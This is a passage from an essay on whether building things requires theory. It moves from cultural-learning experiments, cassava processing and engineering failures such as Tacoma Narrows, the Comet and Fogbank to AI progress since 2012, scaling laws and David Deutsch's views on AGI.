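A newer experiment shows that a wrong idea can stop improvement almost completely. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (2026), Saral, Singh and colleagues, including Derex, asked 480 people to feed nine plants in a simulated field. Blue nutrients cost 2 units, yellow 6 and red 10. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, for a total of 18 units. Each participant made six attempts, with scores that varied partly at random, and then wrote advice. The participants formed 40 chains of four generations, with three people in each generation. Everyone after the first generation chose one of three predecessors to learn from.

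Participants in half of the chains saw grey plants, and their scores rose by about 17 points per generation, from about 660. Participants in the other half saw the same plants in colour, and many of them matched the nutrients to the flowers, giving red to a red flower and a mixture of red and blue to a purple one. Matching the whole field in this way meant a loss of 98 units. Scores in these chains did not improve significantly.

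The people who saw coloured plants were just as willing to learn from success as those who saw grey plants. They chose the highest-scoring predecessor 78% of the time, compared with 72% in the grey-plant group. But they tried fewer different solutions because they found the same mistake convincing. Only 52% of their attempts were unique, compared with 78% in the grey-plant group, so they had fewer good solutions to copy.

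People may also inherit a good procedure that later stops working. In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, O'Madagain and Tomasello accept that copying a technique without understanding it works while conditions stay the same. But they argue that people who need to adapt the technique, for instance because the usual material has run out, will often have to know why it worked.

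In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) tested a version of this idea with 1,093 people in 12 groups, each lasting six generations. Participants chose bait in a simulated fishing task and left advice for the next generation. Each bait caught one kind of fish 90% of the time and another kind 10% of the time. These odds stayed the same in half of the groups and reversed every generation in the others, where advice to use a particular bait went from being right 90% of the time to being wrong 90% of the time.

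The researchers did not tell participants about the reversals, or that messages from people who chose better bait were more likely to survive. In the stable groups, 96% of the final messages mentioned bait and 24% mentioned fish. In the changing groups, 79% mentioned fish, so readers knew what to aim for but had to find the right bait themselves. Many messages in these groups also described which bait caught which fish, but this was often out of date by the time anyone read it. Only the stable groups got better at choosing bait over the generations. The experiment supports the view that a recipe is most useful in a stable world. It gives less support to the view that explanations solve the problem of change, because participants passed on what they had observed and had no deeper theory that could have predicted the reversals.

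### Improving a device and inventing one

All of these tasks are small. The wheel has only four adjustable parts, and the researchers had already decided what the parts were, how they could move and what counted as success. Participants could therefore discover a better wheel but not a new kind of machine. The Wright brothers, by contrast, had to work out that a glider needed a movable tail.

An experiment in which people wove baskets to carry rice comes slightly closer to invention, because the participants had to make the object themselves, although they already knew what a basket was. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (2015), Zwirner and Thornton suggest that reasoning about causes probably helped beginners to plan and build their first basket. If they are right, understanding may matter more at the start, when there is nothing to copy, than during later improvement. But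 they inferred that reasoning helped from the participants' success, and did not compare people who could reason about baskets with people who couldn't.

### Hadza bows

Real tools are much more complicated than the wheel, and their makers have years to learn about them. The Hadza of northern Tanzania get most of their meat by hunting with bows. Boys as young as three make their first attempts at a bow, and more than 95% of men own one. Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. The researchers asked the bow makers to predict how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the bow's noise, and compared the answers with engineering research.

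One question was about brace height, the distance between the bow and its string when nobody is pulling it, and others were about matters such as the strength needed to draw the bow. A greater brace height usually makes the arrow slower, because the string pushes it over a shorter distance. The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports that older men did no better than younger ones, and that nobody stood out as knowing far more than the rest. Custom seemed to determine some design choices that the makers could in principle have changed to improve performance.

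These results show that people can make and pass on an excellent tool without fully understanding how it works. They are weaker evidence about how the bow developed, because its inventors and improvers may have known things that today's makers have forgotten or never needed. The Hadza also understood part of how their bows work, so the study doesn't show that people could have developed them with no understanding. Harris thinks copying and causal knowledge both contribute.

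### Taking the poison out of cassava

Henrich's best-known example is cassava, a starchy root that feeds hundreds of millions of people. Bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the solids from the liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Grating breaks open the plant's cells and lets an enzyme release the cyanide, which washes away or escapes as gas. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, which presents Henrich's case, notes that societies in the Americas that have relied on bitter cassava for thousands of years show no sign of chronic cyanide poisoning.

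With cassava, unlike in the wheel experiment, feedback is slow and misleading. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *Cassavas*, Henrich imagines a woman who drops some of the more tiresome processing steps. The shorter process still removes the bitter taste, and her family seems healthy. Symptoms, which can include paralysed legs and a swollen thyroid gland, appear only years later. Henrich concludes that she would have done better to trust tradition than her own experiments. He adds that the Portuguese took cassava to Africa without the processing methods, and that chronic poisoning is still a problem there.

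Some writers doubt that people developed the process blindly. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, question whether cassava is a case of uncritical copying, and their title suggests that people may have processed it for taste. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, thinks the process more likely came from careful observation and reasoning about cause and effect. The same commenter speculates, without offering evidence, that Amazonian peoples may have evolved some resistance to cyanide, which would make the comparison with Africa misleading.

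Nobody recorded how the process began, so neither side can prove its account. People who knew nothing about cyanide could still have noticed that badly prepared roots made them ill within hours, and lengthened the process to prevent it. That would explain the steps that prevent sudden poisoning better than those that prevent slow poisoning. Henrich's argument explains why people should keep a long procedure better than it explains how they found it.

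Chemists who understood the enzyme eventually found the kind of shortcut that Henrich's imaginary woman could not safely find by taste. If people wet cassava flour, spread it in a thin layer and leave it for a few hours, most of the remaining cyanide escapes as gas.

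## Failures and lost techniques: what building without theory costs

Like Henrich's imaginary cassava cook, engineers have made mistakes with bridges and aircraft that were discovered only later, and so did a navy with medicine. People often cite such cases to support the weak claim that things built without a theory are harder to improve, repair, reproduce or trust. But several of the builders had good theories, so it matters exactly what they knew and didn't know.

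### Tacoma Narrows: a correct theory that left out moving air

In 1938 Clark Eldridge, an engineer for Washington State, designed a conventional suspension bridge for the Tacoma Narrows, a windy strait, with a steel truss 25 feet deep to keep the deck stiff. EARTH magazine's *Washington suffers a pair of debilitating bridge failures* reports that the federal agency paying for most of the project insisted on hiring Leon Moisseiff, who had worked on the Golden Gate Bridge. Moisseiff replaced the truss with solid girders only 8 feet deep, which made the bridge lighter and cheaper.

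Moisseiff relied on deflection theory, which engineers use to calculate how a suspension bridge shares a load between its cables and its deck. When a heavy lorry pushes the deck down, it also pulls the cables out of shape, and the tension in the cables resists this. On a long bridge, this resistance is so strong that the deck needs little stiffness of its own. The theory is correct about this, and Moisseiff's bridge was strong enough to carry its traffic and to withstand the steady sideways push of a much stronger wind than the one that destroyed it. But the theory did not cover what happens when a moving deck changes the flow of air around it.

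The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in July 1940. On 7 November, in a 42-mile-per-hour wind, the deck began to twist violently, and it fell about an hour later. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, said he was "completely at a loss to explain the collapse", according to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*. Three engineers who investigated for the federal government blamed the bridge's excessive flexibility. They added that engineers understood aerodynamic forces so poorly that they needed to test models of suspension bridges in wind tunnels.

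*Self-oscillation* (2011) explains that the deck's own motion altered the airflow, so that the air pushed the deck in the direction it was already going. Friction normally makes a swing die away, but if the wind adds more energy in each swing than friction removes, the swings grow. At 5% growth per swing, they would be 11 times as large after 50 swings, or about four minutes. People often attribute the collapse to resonance, in which regular pushes arrive in time with a structure's natural swing, but *Tacoma Bridge Failure* points out that the timing was wrong. A wind of that speed should have produced about one swirl of air a second, while the bridge moved back and forth about once every five seconds.

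Researchers still disagree about why the deck suddenly changed from moving up and down to twisting. *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges* (2013) concluded that no plausible explanation was available. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) then proposed one that depends only on the structure, not on the air. Engineers solved the problem before they had a complete explanation, largely by making bridges stiffer and testing designs in wind tunnels. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950 and is still in use, has a deep, stiff truss, and WSDOT reports that the federal government now requires wind-tunnel tests for bridges it helps to pay for.

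Engineers with less theory had also built safer bridges. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge in the nineteenth century, studied suspension bridges that the wind had destroyed and added trusses and diagonal cables to steady his own. He couldn't have calculated the forces that twisted the Tacoma deck. His successors used deflection theory to show that traffic didn't require so much stiffness, and forgot that stiffness had also protected bridges from the wind. This partial theory gave Tacoma's designers the confidence to leave out the extra stiffness. Engineers who have studied Eldridge's old-fashioned design for Tacoma think it would still be standing.

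The unexpected movement of several other new suspension bridges in the late 1930s had been a warning. Henry Petroski, a civil engineer at Duke University who studied failures, writes in American Scientist (2004) that engineers added cables to steady the bridges but could not agree on where to put them.

### The Comet: a test that made the cabin stronger

The British de Havilland Comet, which entered service in May 1952, was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It flew so high that its cabin had to be pressurized, so its metal skin stretched and relaxed on every flight. Engineers already knew that repeating a load often enough can crack metal that would easily survive it once. The Scottish engineer William Rankine presented a paper on broken railway axles in 1843, according to an article in American Scientist. Nevil Shute had even published a novel, *No Highway*, whose hero predicts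 that metal fatigue will cause an airliner to crash. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the government's lawyer cited the novel when he opened the inquiry into the Comet.

De Havilland had tested the cabin for fatigue. According to a letter in IMechE's *Readers letters*, the company's engineers first pressurized a front section of the cabin about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure, and 2,000 times to slightly above the working pressure. The same section then survived 16,000 cycles at working pressure, against a target of 10,000 flights.

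In January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near the island of Elba after about 1,290 flights, killing all 35 people on board. Engineers did not know the cause, so they reinforced some 60 parts that they suspected, and Comets began to carry passengers again in March. The repairs had missed the cause, and sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples after about 900 flights, killing 21 people.

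Investigators then put a whole Comet cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out of it to imitate flights. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that water hardly compresses, so the cabin would not explode as it might have with air, and the investigators could repair it and continue testing. The cabin failed after 1,230 real flights and 1,830 simulated ones, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. A crack had spread from the corner of a window, where stress concentrates. The investigators estimated that an ordinary flight stressed the metal there to about 70% of its breaking strength, far more than the designers had expected.

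The original test had misled de Havilland because the high pressures at the start permanently stretched the metal at the corners. When the pressure dropped, the surrounding metal squeezed these stretched patches. Each later cycle had to overcome the squeeze before it could pull on them, so cracks formed much more slowly. The engineers had accidentally made the test section more durable than any Comet in service. More cycles on the same section would only have increased their confidence. To see the mistake, they needed to know how an early overload protects metal, or to test a second cabin without overloading it first.

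Walker (1956), in *Pressure‐cabin Fatigue*, wrote that the tests during the investigation had shown fatigue in cabins to be a more critical problem than people had generally supposed. De Havilland gave later Comets thicker skins and rounder windows. In the early 1960s the American engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues found a way to estimate how fast a crack grows:

growth per flight = C(σ√(πa))ᵐ

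Here σ is the change in stress during a flight, a is the size of the crack, and C and m are constants that depend on the metal. If m is 4, a typical value for aluminium alloys, a 25% increase in stress makes a crack grow about 2.4 times as fast (1.25⁴ ≈ 2.4). Engineers use this rule to decide how often to inspect an aircraft. But the rule is a curve fitted to measurements, so even the repair relied partly on an observed pattern.

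### Do bridges collapse every thirty years?

In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker argued that Tacoma belonged to a pattern. The engineer Sean Brady, in *the 30 year failure cycle*, reports that they examined 143 accidents. These included major collapses in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970, 28 to 33 years apart. Each involved a different type of bridge, and in each case designers had extended a successful method to a larger bridge, where something that had hardly mattered in smaller ones became decisive.

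A short, thick steel strut fails when the load crushes the metal, and its length makes no difference. A long, thin one buckles, or bends sideways, first, at a load inversely proportional to the square of its length, so a strut twice as long can carry only a quarter as much. A designer who had only ever used short struts would get no warning from experience that longer ones could buckle. The collapse of the Quebec Bridge in 1907 began when struts buckled, although mathematicians had understood buckling since the eighteenth century. Sibly and Walker thought that engineers gradually forgot the limits of their methods, until somebody "simply extended the design method once too often". They suggested that thirty years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next, but offered the timing only as a point for discussion.

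Petroski used the pattern to suggest in the early 1990s that another major failure might happen around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to its towers. No completed cable-stayed bridge collapsed. Instead, he counted two footbridges as failures, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris, which opened in 1999, and the Millennium Bridge in London, which opened in 2000. Neither fell, but both swayed so much that they had to close.

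The footbridges fit Sibly and Walker's explanation well. Designers had ignored the small sideways push of each footstep, which didn't matter until footbridges became long and light. The Paris team had tested its bridge with 150 people dancing and still missed the problem. Petroski says people on the swaying bridges fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. According to *Self-oscillation*, people trying to walk straight push in time with the sway. Engineers stopped the London bridge from swaying by fitting nearly 90 dampers.

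But the footbridges are weak evidence for the thirty-year cycle, because Petroski had expected a different type of bridge and a much worse failure. After a bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, killing 13 people, he told Discover in *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that 2007 "might still be in the range". He later excluded the collapse because its cause was undersized connecting plates, not a new kind of behaviour. If collapses can be up to seven years early or late, 15 years out of every 30 qualify, so a collapse at a random time has an even chance of fitting.

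Later disasters don't support the pattern much either. Corrosion played a large part in the collapse of a bridge in Genoa that killed 43 people in 2018, and a ship knocked down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in 2024. The Koror–Babeldaob Bridge in Palau, which had a record span for its type when it opened in 1977, is a better match. Its concrete slowly deformed much more than the designers had calculated, the middle sagged by over a metre, and the bridge collapsed in 1996, soon after repairs. The next date in Petroski's sequence is about 2030, but Sibly and Walker's explanation for the failures is much more convincing than their supposedly regular timing.

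### How Britain lost a cure for scurvy

In 1747 James Lind, a surgeon in the Royal Navy, tried six treatments on 12 sailors with scurvy, two men per treatment. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest, and one of them was fit for duty after six days. From 1795 the navy issued lemon juice widely, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships. Nobody knew why the juice worked, but many doctors thought it was the acid.

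In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Vitamin C prevents scurvy because the body needs it to make strong connective tissue. The limes contained less of it than the lemons, and exposure to air and copper pipes destroyed some of what they had. Experiments in 1918 found that lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as lemon juice. People who believed the acid theory had no reason to worry about the switch, because limes are at least as acidic as lemons.

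The navy's usual daily ration of juice was three quarters of an ounce, or about 21 millilitres. Fresh lemon juice contains about 39 milligrams of vitamin C per 100 millilitres, so the ration would have supplied about 8 milligrams. Roughly 10 milligrams a day prevents scurvy, and other food could make up the difference. Juice a quarter as strong would have supplied only 2 milligrams.

Hardly anyone noticed at first, because steamships had made voyages shorter and sailors could eat fresh food in port. Then a British expedition took lime juice to the Arctic in 1875, and about half of its men developed scurvy. Some doctors began to doubt that citrus juice had ever prevented the disease. By the time Robert Falcon Scott sailed for the Antarctic in 1901, many blamed scurvy on poisons in badly preserved meat. Scott's men got scurvy even though their doctors checked the tins, and they recovered after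 eating fresh seal meat, which contains some vitamin C. On Scott's next expedition, his second-in-command nearly died of scurvy in 1912.

In 1907, two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, made a crucial discovery partly by luck. They were feeding grain to guinea pigs to produce a different disease, and the animals developed something very like scurvy. Guinea pigs, unlike most animals, can't make their own vitamin C, so scientists could now use them to test any food against scurvy. More than a decade before chemists identified the vitamin in about 1932, these tests showed that limes were less effective against scurvy than lemons.

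A captain who had followed the recipe of 1795 exactly would have kept his crew healthy, but a wrong theory persuaded people that they could safely change it. Recipes do have to change, though, when supplies run out or prices rise, and people who know only that lemons work can't tell what could replace them. People who knew about vitamin C would have measured how much of it the limes contained.

### Fogbank: an ingredient nobody had listed

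Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it after 1989 and dismantled the main production plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, began a programme to refurbish one type and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the NNSA had kept few records of the manufacturing process and that almost all the experts had retired or left.

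The NNSA knew this was one of the greatest risks to the programme. In its own review of an earlier refurbishment, it had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". It planned to build a new plant early, practise in a small pilot plant and develop a substitute, but it didn't carry out any of these plans properly. In March 2007 it found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the delays and problems cost $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for a substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready.

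The Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the technical problem in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009, in an article summarised by The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their version produced a purer material than the original Fogbank, which had contained an impurity it needed to work properly. The first makers had never recognised this, so they had not recorded or controlled the impurity. Once the new team found out, they changed the process to ensure the right amount was present.

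Thompson's evolved circuit had a similar hidden dependence on peculiarities of its own chip. Mokyr argues that poorly understood techniques stop improving, but the Fogbank engineers had trouble even repeating what their predecessors had done. Better records would have helped them, but the first makers could not have recorded something they had not noticed. Once the new team found the cause, they could control a step that had previously worked by accident.

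In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. It said it had met the normal difficulties of starting up a complex process, made worse by retirements. Both this and the Los Alamos account could be true if the recipe survived on paper but left out the impurity. The delay also had causes besides ignorance. GAO mostly blames poor management, and notes that the new plant opened about a year late, which almost exactly matches the delay to the warheads.

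### Marconi and the curve of the Earth

On 12 December 1901, in Newfoundland, Guglielmo Marconi reported hearing three faint clicks, the letter S in Morse code, from his transmitter in Cornwall, about 3,400 kilometres away. Physicists knew that radio waves, like light, travel in straight lines and bend only slightly around obstacles. A straight line between the stations would pass about 225 kilometres below the surface of the Atlantic at its midpoint. Marconi had no good theoretical reason to expect a signal, but he tried because his earlier signals had already gone further than the horizon seemed to allow.

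Some historians doubt that Marconi heard the clicks, since only he and an assistant were listening and conditions were poor in daylight. Better evidence came two months later, when a machine on a ship printed signals from Cornwall at distances of up to about 3,400 kilometres at night. During the day the signals faded out at about 1,100 kilometres. In 1902 Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside independently suggested that an electrically conducting layer high in the atmosphere sends the waves back down, and experiments in 1924 confirmed that it exists. Physicists had been right about radio waves but had not known about the layer, so someone who insisted on a theory before trying would have had no reason to build the station.

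Engineers then made the opposite mistake by trusting measurements too far. In about 1911, Louis Austin and Louis Cohen fitted a formula to measurements of long-distance signal strength. In it, a signal weakens by a factor of e^(−0.0015d/√λ), with the distance d and wavelength λ in kilometres. Over 3,400 kilometres, this factor makes a 100-metre wave about a million times weaker than a 5-kilometre one. Engineers therefore built huge transmitters for long waves and left short waves to amateurs. In 1923, amateurs in America and France exchanged messages across the Atlantic on a wavelength of about 110 metres, using modest equipment. The formula had worked for long waves, but short waves reach distant places mainly by way of the upper atmosphere.

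### Designs that never had an inquiry

All these cases except Marconi's come from things that went wrong, which is the reverse of the survivorship bias in lists of great inventions. A failure leads to an investigation, and investigators can nearly always find something the builders didn't know. They rarely examine the many structures whose builders were just as ignorant but had no trouble. Medieval masons built cathedrals by rules of proportion, without a theory of forces. A list of disasters would include Beauvais, where the high vaults fell in 1284, but not Chartres, which has stood for 800 years. Nobody knows how many other buildings went up under the same rules, so we can't calculate how often the rules failed.

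Success is also a poor guide to whether a design was sound. Petroski told Discover that if the Titanic had missed the iceberg, people would have called it a great design and built even bigger liners. The Bronx–Whitestone Bridge in New York opened in 1939 with shallow, solid girders much like those at Tacoma, and it also moved in the wind. Its engineers added cables to steady it, then added trusses after the Tacoma collapse. It is still in use, although its designers knew no more than Moisseiff did about how wind could twist a bridge.

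## Artificial intelligence since 2012: what was built and what its builders knew

AI is a more direct test of Deutsch's forecast than bridges, which a defender of his could say are simpler than minds. AI's builders have had fourteen years to test the forecast since his essay came out in October 2012. That same month, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a contest for programs that recognise objects in photographs. Their program's five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning program was a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers, trained in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Most of the well-known AI systems since then use the same general method on a far larger scale.

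### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a strict limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof that he had found with its model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after they had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and several independently written checkers had accepted it. One of these checkers took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

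The proof was joint work. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he began with an easier version of the setting, then directed the search towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a decisive suggestion near the end.

In September OpenAI had solved another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Physicists already had these equations in 1845 but could not solve them for a wing. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that OpenAI also put its result into Lean. Checking the 166-page paper this way took 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 working hours to translate it into Lean by hand.

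AI systems have also improved at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Progress was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions in which the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

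These systems still struggle with some tasks that people find easy. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, describes a test of 522 questions about pictures and short videos, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People got 93.1% right, while the best AI system in October, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. It often went wrong because it missed the one detail that decided the answer or mistook one object for another.

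Nobody has yet built an AGI in the ordinary sense, but a single model can now write software, translate contracts and work on unsolved mathematics. In 2020 Benzon could still say that nobody had any idea how to get from chess programs to a machine with a broad range of abilities. Deutsch had argued that progress at particular tasks leads away from generality, as it did in chess, but the evidence is now against him on that point.

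### Small corrections, repeated trillions of times

A language model starts out as a network of random numbers, called weights. The computer takes a passage of text, and the network calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Suppose the passage is "the cat sat on the", the next word is "mat", and the network gave "mat" a probability of 10%. The error is then −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. For each weight, the computer works out how much a slight increase would raise or lower this error, which is the slope of the error for that weight. Then it changes every weight a little:

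new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After the correction, the network might give "mat" a probability of 11%, which lowers the error to 2.21. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Like the clicks of the safe, the slopes guide each correction. Testing 70 billion weights one at a time would take 70 billion runs of the network for a single correction. An algorithm called backpropagation uses calculus to find all the slopes in one backward pass, which takes only about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. The network comes to follow rules of grammar and arithmetic, more or less, because doing so lowers the error, though nobody writes those rules into it.

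Builders then train the model further by scoring its answers. The scores come from people or from a program, which might, for instance, run the code the model has written. This is search, as in Thompson's experiment with the circuit, and it depends on a good test. Mathematics has an exceptionally good one because the proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. That is probably part of why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, and also a reason not to assume equal success where nobody can check the answers.

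The builders understood a good deal about training. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter worked out why networks with many layers hardly learned anything. The correction to an early layer is multiplied by one factor for each later layer. With the S-shaped function that was then common, this factor was at most 0.25, so over ten layers the correction could shrink to about a millionth (0.25^10), unless large weights made up for it. Designers later switched to functions that don't shrink the correction this way, and added shortcuts that let it bypass layers. By 2015 a team at Microsoft could train a network with 152 layers.

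Builders made other choices only because they worked. Nearly all language models are based on a design called the transformer. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of its inventors, tried several variants of one of its components and found that some gave better results. He offered no explanation, and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Many later models use one of his variants.

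Builders therefore know how to build a language model, and they understand in detail how training works. They mostly don't know which weights do what in the finished model, or how the weights together produce a proof or a joke. Interpretability researchers are trying to find out.

### A curve that predicts error

Training a large model costs millions of dollars, so builders want to know beforehand how well it will turn out. They use scaling laws, curves fitted to the results of smaller models. The best known comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula:

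L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error per token on new text, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The best fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The team used its results to design a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. For a model of this size and this much text, the formula's second term is about 0.08 and its third about 0.16. Adding them to 1.69 gives a predicted error of about 1.94 (the terms were rounded only after adding). DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had taken about as much computation to train, but it had 280 billion weights and only 300 billion tokens of text. The formula gives a higher error for Gopher,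 1.99, because the model was too large for the amount of text.

Gopher was out of balance partly because of an earlier scaling law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had concluded that ten times as much computation called for a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. They blamed the discrepancy on how Kaplan's team had reduced the step size during training. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both results and found that the step size reduction made little difference. The discrepancy came mainly from other causes, such as leaving the network's last layer out of the count of computation.

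Hoffmann's formula needed correcting too. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a graph in the paper and found that the published curve fitted them poorly. Their fit puts Chinchilla's error at 1.97, close to the original formula's figure, but raises E, the error that no amount of growth could remove, from 1.69 to 1.82. The two curves give nearly the same errors for models of the kind that DeepMind had trained but differ at the distant limit, as one would expect of an empirical regularity. ITER's designers took a similar risk when they extrapolated from smaller fusion machines.

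Even a perfect forecast of a model's error is little help in predicting what the model will be able to do. Chinchilla's error of 1.94 means that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14.4%, and Gopher's error of 1.99 means about 13.6%. Nobody could have calculated from these figures that Chinchilla would get 67.6% on a broad multiple-choice exam on which Gopher got 60%. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, but that some abilities remained hard to predict.

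New abilities are hard to predict partly because the chance of error compounds over many steps. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about once in 200 attempts (0.9^50). At 98% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. A steady improvement in the steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability. Someone who knew how often the model gets each step right could predict the jump, but that rate can't be worked out from the model's average error over all kinds of text.

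Builders no longer follow Hoffmann's advice closely. It gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, but a company with millions of users also has to pay to run the model, and a small model is cheaper to run. In 2024 Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Since OpenAI released o1 that year, developers have also relied much more on rewarding correct solutions and on letting a model write out its reasoning at length before it answers, neither of which Hoffmann's formula covers.

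### "The Bitter Lesson" and the search for a theory

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Deutsch. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that seventy years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, then in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but methods based on search or learning overtook those programs as computers got cheaper. Sutton thought that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so people should build methods that can find this complexity rather than try to build it in by hand.

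If Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is right, a theory of how people think may even hold builders back. But the essay lists only the general methods that succeeded, not those that used a lot of computation and failed, so its evidence suffers from survivorship bias. Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the successful methods still relied on human ingenuity, only in a different place. Networks that recognise photographs, for example, work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture.

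Better ideas contributed a great deal. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, ten years of new ideas would reduce that computation by a factor of about 33,000 (2^15). Unlike Deutsch's builders, who only add floors to a tower, AI researchers kept changing the design as they made their systems larger, although few of the changes came from a theory of thought.

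Sutton doesn't see language models as a vindication. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he called them a dead end because they learn by imitating what people write rather than from the consequences of their own actions.

Theorists have meanwhile tried to explain why deep learning works. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took a standard set of 50,000 labelled photographs and shuffled the labels at random, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". Ordinary networks still memorised every label. With the correct labels, the same networks did well on new photographs too. This contradicted the usual explanation, that a model does well on new examples because it isn't flexible enough to memorise the old ones. Someone who had waited for theory to justify these networks would not have built them, just as Marconi would not have built his station.

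Mathematicians have had more success with networks whose layers are infinitely wide. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that training such a network follows equations simple enough to solve. But in their version the network's internal features hardly change during training, and real networks probably work well largely because they learn useful features. Greg Yang and colleagues studied a different infinite-width limit, in which the features do change, and derived rules for adjusting the step size as a network gets wider. In 2022 they chose the settings on a model with 40 million weights and used them unchanged on one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published version of the same size, and finding the settings took only 7% as much computation as training it. Like Haber's theory for ammonia, this one ruled out most of the search before anyone built the full-scale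 version.

Other theorists have tried to derive the scaling laws themselves. In one account, the examples in the training data lie on a d-dimensional surface, which a larger network divides into smaller patches. The more dimensions the surface has, the more patches it takes to halve their width, so the more slowly the error falls as the network grows. This would explain the shape of the curves and why α is small. But nobody can yet calculate from a network's design and training text what the trained model will be able to do, so deep learning still lacks a governing theory of the kind rocketry has.

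### Deutsch accepts a test

On a podcast in September 2025, Deutsch said that language models help him write perhaps twice as fast, but are heading in almost the opposite direction from AGI. He called AGI the "one kind of program that we don't understand even in principle" (transcript in Sana, *David Deutsch*). When his hosts asked what would be a sign that AGI was coming, he said it would be a published theory of what general intelligence is and why a program with that property would have it, rather than anything in a machine.

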